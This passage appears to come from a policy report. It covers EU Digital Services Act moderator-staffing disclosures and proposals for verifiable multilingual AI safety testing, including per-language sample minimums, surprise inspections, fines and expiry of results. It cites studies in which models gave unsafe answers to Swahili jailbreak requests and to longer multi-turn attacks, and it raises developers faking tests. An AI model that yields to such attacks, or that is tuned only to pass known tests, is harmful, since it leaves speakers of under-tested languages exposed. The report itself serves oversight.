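The EU's Digital Services Act requires disclosure but sets no minimum level of service. Very large platforms (at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) must report the people they use for content moderation, "broken down by each applicable official language", according to DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023). They must also describe the moderators' qualifications, language skills and training.

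The first reports revealed large differences. X had more than 2,000 moderators whose primary language was English but at most two each for Italian, Dutch, Polish and several other languages, according to *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024).

TikTok provides the best sign that publication may have improved staffing in small languages. *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight* (Kroet, October 2024) used TikTok's report to show how few moderators these languages had. A later TikTok report, reproduced by INACH, a network of groups that monitor online hate, gives higher numbers for all four small languages below.

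| Language | TikTok moderators, first half of 2024 | Later report |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1,498 | 1,524 |
| French | 634 | 509 |
| German | 597 | 532 |
| Latvian | 10 | 22 |
| Lithuanian | 10 | 19 |
| Croatian | 8 | 29 |
| Estonian | 6 | 17 |

Embarrassment may have played a part, but so may growth in those markets or a change in how TikTok counts people who speak several languages. TikTok cut its moderation staff overall, reporting 6,354 moderators for the EU in October 2024 and 3,738 for the first half of 2026, according to Social Media Today. Over roughly the same period, its EU users rose from 150 million to 189 million, so the number of moderators per million users fell from about 42 to 20.

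X cut content moderation in some EU languages even though it had to publish the figures. Its second report showed almost 20% fewer moderators than its first, and coverage of seven EU languages, down from 11, according to the European Commission's *Commission requests information from X on decreasing content moderation resources*. X had removed its moderators for Bulgarian, Croatian, Latvian and Polish. Euronews (2024) reported that a representative of X argued that automated tools were more effective than people. The published figures allowed the Commission to notice the cuts and demand internal documents.

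Researchers could also compare staffing with use. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* found that, relative to the amount of content, languages such as Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic had on average only 7.5% as many moderators as English on X and 55% as many on YouTube. X had similar numbers of moderators for Italian and Bulgarian, although users posted 78 times as much in Italian, according to The Media Leader's *Social platforms’ ‘language blind spots’ in content moderation bring brand safety concerns*.

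The number of moderators doesn't show whether users are safe. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) estimates that the staff Twitter (now X) reported in 2023 could cover only about 1% of the hate-speech moderation needed in Spanish and 25% in German. A coverage table for AI has the same limitation if it reports how many people worked on a test but not how often the model failed.

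The platforms must also publish the accuracy of their automated moderation in each of the EU's 24 official languages. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) checked the reports for the second half of 2025, the first to use a standard EU template. Of eight large platforms, only Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 languages. X gave them for seven. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest reported by neither language nor country.

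Even complete figures could mislead. Facebook reported an accuracy of 100%, after rounding, but a recall of 52%, so its systems missed almost half of the content they should have caught. YouTube reported an accuracy of 98.9% for users' content but a recall of 0.15%, which is so low that it may reflect a mistake or an unusual definition. High overall agreement also hid missed failures in the Japanese grading results.

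X reported more English-speaking moderators than moderators in total. Trujillo and colleagues recommend software that checks each report against the required format before publication. It could reject an impossible total or a missing language, but it couldn't detect a plausible but false number.

### Making a test hard to fake

A duty to test should require developers to report, for each coverage cell, the number of independent test items, how people wrote or translated them, how many answers failed, and how native speakers checked the items and grades. Developers that use an automated grader should also report the share of unsafe answers it caught. The New Delhi commitments don't require any of these details.

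The minimum sample also has to apply to each cell rather than to a combined total, as in China's question banks. One Hausa resource in the audit has only 14 test prompts. A model that handled all 14 safely could still fail up to about 19% of similar requests. A minimum of 300 independent items would reduce that limit to 1%, but recycled posts shouldn't count towards the 300.

Outside inspectors should choose which cells to examine after the developer submits its results, so the developer can't prepare only those cells. They would open the files, count the items and have native speakers regrade some answers. At the prices assumed earlier, having three people regrade 100 answers in each of four languages would cost about $6,000, plus the inspectors' time.

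Inspection works only if the penalty is large enough. Suppose a developer can save a sum *S* by faking a test, and inspectors detect the fake with probability *d*. A fine *F* makes faking unprofitable when

*d × F > S*

If a developer saves $202,500 by skipping a full human-written test and inspectors check four languages out of 40, the fine has to exceed about $2 million to make skipping unprofitable. An automated test with human checks costs $10,770, so the fine has to exceed only about $108,000, which makes the cheaper test easier to enforce. Under the old American rules on paediatric studies, there was no fine, so sending more letters would have put little financial pressure on companies.

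A regulator with little power to impose fines could make payment depend on testing instead. For example, a health ministry buying a chatbot for its clinics could hold back part of the price until the developer delivers results from safety tests run in the local language. The developer would then have a reason to finish on time, which many drug companies lacked once their products were on sale.

Test results also need an expiry date, because models and the ways people misuse them change. Onuoha and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which a model gave unsafe answers to about 83% of Swahili requests designed to get past its safeguards. A 2026 study found that newer models largely resisted such single requests, but still gave harmful responses in roughly 42% to 71% of longer conversations, depending on the model and language. A developer that kept using the 2023 test would find few unsafe answers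 and miss the failures in longer conversations.

Onuoha and colleagues suggest that the weakness persists because African languages have so few realistic test conversations. That shortage can't be the whole explanation, because they also report that longer attacks work about as well in English, which has far more data. Developers may have concentrated on the failures that public tests measured. Either way, a regulator should require new kinds of test items as well as replacements for old ones.

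A sensible rule would make a result expire after a year or when the developer replaces the model, whichever comes first. The developer could rerun most of the old items and add new ones to cover changes in use or misuse. If it missed the deadline, the entry for Hausa in its coverage table would go back to "unknown".
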